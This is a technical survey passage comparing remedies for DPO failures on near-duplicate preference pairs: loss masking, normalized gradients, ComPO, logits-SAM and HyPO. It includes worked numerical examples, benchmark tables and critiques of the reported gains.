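Another approach removes the shared text from the loss. After the main DPO training, the Ling models sometimes ignored formatting instructions. The Ling Team built pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, then masked everything except the format-specific parts when computing the DPO loss. They wanted to avoid penalizing valid reasoning just because it appeared in a rejected answer.

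The extra training raised scores on all seven listed benchmarks, by an average of 2.1 points. The gain was 6.6 points on GaoKao, a test based on China's university entrance exam, and 0.5 on MATH. The models evidently didn't collapse on pairs that shared all their reasoning. But there is no comparison with training on the same pairs without the mask, so the gains could come from the data instead. The benchmarks also have formatting requirements, so a model can score higher by formatting the same solutions correctly.

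Masking shared text has a limited effect because text before the first difference already cancels in the loss. If the reasoning comes first and only the format of the final line differs, masking the reasoning changes nothing. Masking helps only with shared text after the first difference, and it can't prevent the update's side effects on a shared opening.

Sparse preference optimization, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proposed, has the same limits if it selects only the tokens that differ. Given "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day", it does let the model learn to prefer "5" after the identical context "Take", without conflicting updates on "mg twice a day". But "twice a day" may be correct after 5 mg and dangerous after 50 mg, and masking the shared words would remove that difference from the loss.

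### Normalized gradients and random trial steps

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also suggested dividing each answer's gradient by its own length before subtracting. With $\rho$ for the cosine between the gradients, the update and its first-order effects are

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+ \rVert} - \frac{g^-}{\lVert g^- \rVert}, \qquad \text{chosen: } \lVert g^+ \rVert(1-\rho), \qquad \text{rejected: } -\lVert g^- \rVert(1-\rho)$$

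The chosen answer can't become less likely and the rejected one can't become more likely, however similar the two are. In the example, if the normalized update has the same length as DPO's, the chosen answer gains 0.41 and the rejected one loses 0.43, so the gap widens by 0.84 instead of 1, a small reduction.

Normalizing the gradients would cleanly test whether entanglement within pairs causes the damage. If the probabilities of the chosen answers in near-duplicate pairs still fell, the cause would have to be other pairs in the batch or effects beyond first order. But the method has to compute two gradients for each pair, each as large as the model.

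A method that avoids computing gradients turns out to follow nearly the same direction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, call it ComPO. "Zeroth-order" means that it only compares models and never differentiates a loss. They first set aside pairs to which the reference model gives log-probabilities within 3 of each other and train with DPO on the rest. ComPO then processes the low-gap pairs as follows:

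1. It freezes the whole network except the output layer, which converts hidden embeddings into logits.
2. It nudges that layer in a random direction by a tiny amount and checks whether the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Only a nudge that does both passes.
3. It repeats this for 1,600 to 1,800 random directions, adds up the ones that passed and subtracts the ones that failed.
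4. It normalizes the sum and keeps only the largest entries, about 1% of the layer for Mistral-7B.
5. If more than 20% of the nudges passed, it moves the layer in the resulting direction, and otherwise it skips the update.

A small nudge passes if it has a positive inner product with $g^+$ and a negative one with $g^-$. By symmetry, the average of the passing directions points along the normalized update above. So ComPO's sum, before step 4 trims it, estimates the normalized gradient of the output layer.

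The share of random nudges that pass equals the angle between the two gradients divided by 360°, so the angle must exceed 72° for more than 20% to pass. The gradients in the example pair are less than 5° apart, so only about 1.3% of nudges would pass and ComPO would skip the pair. ComPO protects pairs with nearly identical gradients mainly by not training on them.

The low-gap pairs in the experiments were evidently not that close. Between 242 and 591 nudges passed for each of the first ten pairs. If these runs used the standard 1,600 directions for Mistral-7B, the average angle was about 86°, which is nearly perpendicular.

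The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own and the score corrects for length.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without low-gap pairs | ComPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

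Removing the low-gap pairs barely changed the results, so they did DPO little harm. ComPO's gains came from only 100 of these pairs. Its score of 26.17 for Mistral-7B Instruct is the best of five runs, which had a mean of 25.02 and a standard deviation of 0.91. The average improvement over ordinary DPO is therefore about 0.9 points, compared with about 2 for the best run. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the same model fell from 14.2 to 10.5. Chen and colleagues link this drop to its shorter answers.

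A further experiment makes it doubtful that ComPO works by keeping low-gap pairs out of DPO training. Chen and colleagues applied ComPO, with 3,300 directions, to a Mistral model that had already trained on every pair with DPO, and the score rose from 24.14 to 27.03. When they started from the model that had skipped the low-gap pairs, the final score was almost the same, at 27.14. Running ComPO on high-gap pairs, or DPO on the same 100 low-gap pairs, would show whether the choice of pairs matters at all.

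In one trial on a single pair with Llama-3-8B Instruct, the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected answer's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes were tiny, and their directions were expected because the method accepts only updates that raise the first and lower the second.

The convergence theorem for a basic version of ComPO assumes that the comparisons follow a single hidden objective, but they can't do so exactly. A step counts as an improvement only if it raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Suppose one step raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 3 and the rejected answer's by 1, and a second step lowers them by 1 and 3. Neither step counts as an improvement, and neither does its reverse, so the objective would have to stay the same across both. Yet together the two steps raise the chosen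 answer's log-probability by 2 and lower the rejected answer's by 2, which counts as an improvement.

### Sharpness-aware updates

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, aim at the squeezing effect. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small parameter changes don't raise the loss much. Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the training time. Luo and colleagues' version, logits-SAM, moves only the output-layer weights $W$ and adds about 2–3%. It computes the gradient at

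$$W + r\,\frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \rVert}$$

where $r$ is the length of the trial move.

Their theory uses Ren's one-token setting. When a step pushes a token down, SAM adds a correction that depends on the curvature of the loss. In the earlier four-token example, pushing down D raised the logits of A, B and C in proportion to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.09. With a correction of strength 1, the proportions become 0.58, 0.27 and 0.13, so A, the most likely token, gets a smaller share of the increase.

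In practice the correction is probably much weaker. The trial move can change the logits at any position by at most $r$ times the length of the hidden embedding. With $r = 0.0001$, the best setting for Pythia-2.8B, and an embedding of length 100, the change is at most 0.01. Still, in runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probabilities of the chosen answers, slowed the fall in those of the rejected answers and kept the most confident answers from gaining probability, as the theory predicts.

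On summaries of Reddit posts, Pythia-2.8B trained with ordinary DPO had a win rate of 84.2% against the model before DPO, as judged by GPT-5-mini. Logits-SAM raised this to 89.6%, but the result depends on $r$. At ten times the best setting the win rate was 84.3%, and at a hundred times it was 81.6%, below ordinary DPO.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest to splitting the results by similarity. They trained Gemma-2B-IT on pairs of its own answers to harmful requests and measured how often it refused. They repeated the training after CHES filtering, which removed the half of the pairs whose answers were most similar by CHES score.

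| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO after CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Logits-SAM added 8.6 points on the training prompts after the filter had removed similar pairs, and 4.3 points without the filter. If it worked by undoing the harm from those pairs, it should have helped less after filtering. This suggests that the two remedies address different problems, which fits the view that similarity and squeezing both contribute. The test rates are weaker evidence because they are all multiples of 1/65, so the gains there probably amount to only six prompts with the filter and three without it.

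### When the reference model prefers the rejected answer

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that weakens training instead of making it overshoot. DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the current model's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. This margin can be large even when the current model ranks the pair wrongly.

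Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3 in log-probability, and training has reduced that gap to 1. The DPO margin is already 2 and the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 0.12, although the model still prefers the rejected answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Even with a reference model already trained with SimPO, about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, meaning that the reference model favoured the rejected answer.

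Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral whenever it prefers the rejected answer:

$$m = \beta\left(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

In a direct comparison on Llama-3-8B, the model ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO. The full method did much better than DPO on chat benchmarks, but it also used a stronger reference model and required a larger gap. Without those additions, the average gain on AlpacaEval fell from 8.9 points to 4.7. Some of the benchmark gain may come from longer answers. For Mistral-7B Instruct, the raw win rate rose from 31.4% to 47.9%, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 35.1% to 38.9%.

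Premature satisfaction probably matters little for near-duplicate pairs, because the two answers share most of their tokens and so usually have a $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ of small magnitude. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ still has a weight of 0.43 when the model first ranks the two answers equally. If two long and different answers have $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -50$, the weight at that point is only 0.007.

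HyPO could make displacement worse for near-duplicates, because it keeps pushing the two answers apart after DPO would have eased off and does nothing to stop the probabilities of both from falling. It also pushes harder than DPO does on pairs with wrong labels, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge. RAPPO does nearly the opposite by discarding some of the pairs that the reference model ranks differently from the label. Which approach is better presumably depends on how often the label is right when the two conflict.

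### What each change gives up

CHES filtering and RAPPO discard whole pairs, and MixDPO discards the rejected answers of hard pairs. The changes in the table keep both answers but have other drawbacks.

| Change | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Supervised term | Part of the contrast between close answers, and closeness to the reference model if $\alpha$ is large |
| Bounded-DPO | Most of the push against the rejected answer once it has become unlikely |
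| SquaredPO | Any incentive to make the chosen answer more than 2.7 times as likely as at the start |
| BNF | The direct comparison between the two answers |
| Masking and sparse preference optimization | Information in shared words whose correctness depends on the edit |
| Normalized gradients | A little of the gap per update, and the time to compute two gradients per pair |
| ComPO | Training of most of the network, and any pair whose gradients are too closely aligned |
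| Logits-SAM | Little computation, but it adds a setting that can make results worse |
| HyPO | The reference model's restraint on pairs where it disagrees with the label |

For pairs of equally good answers, adding a supervised term to the loss helps keep the chosen answer likely, with little downside. When one answer contains a definite error, such as a wrong dose, normalized gradients are preferable because they keep most of the contrast between the answers without making the correct one less likely.
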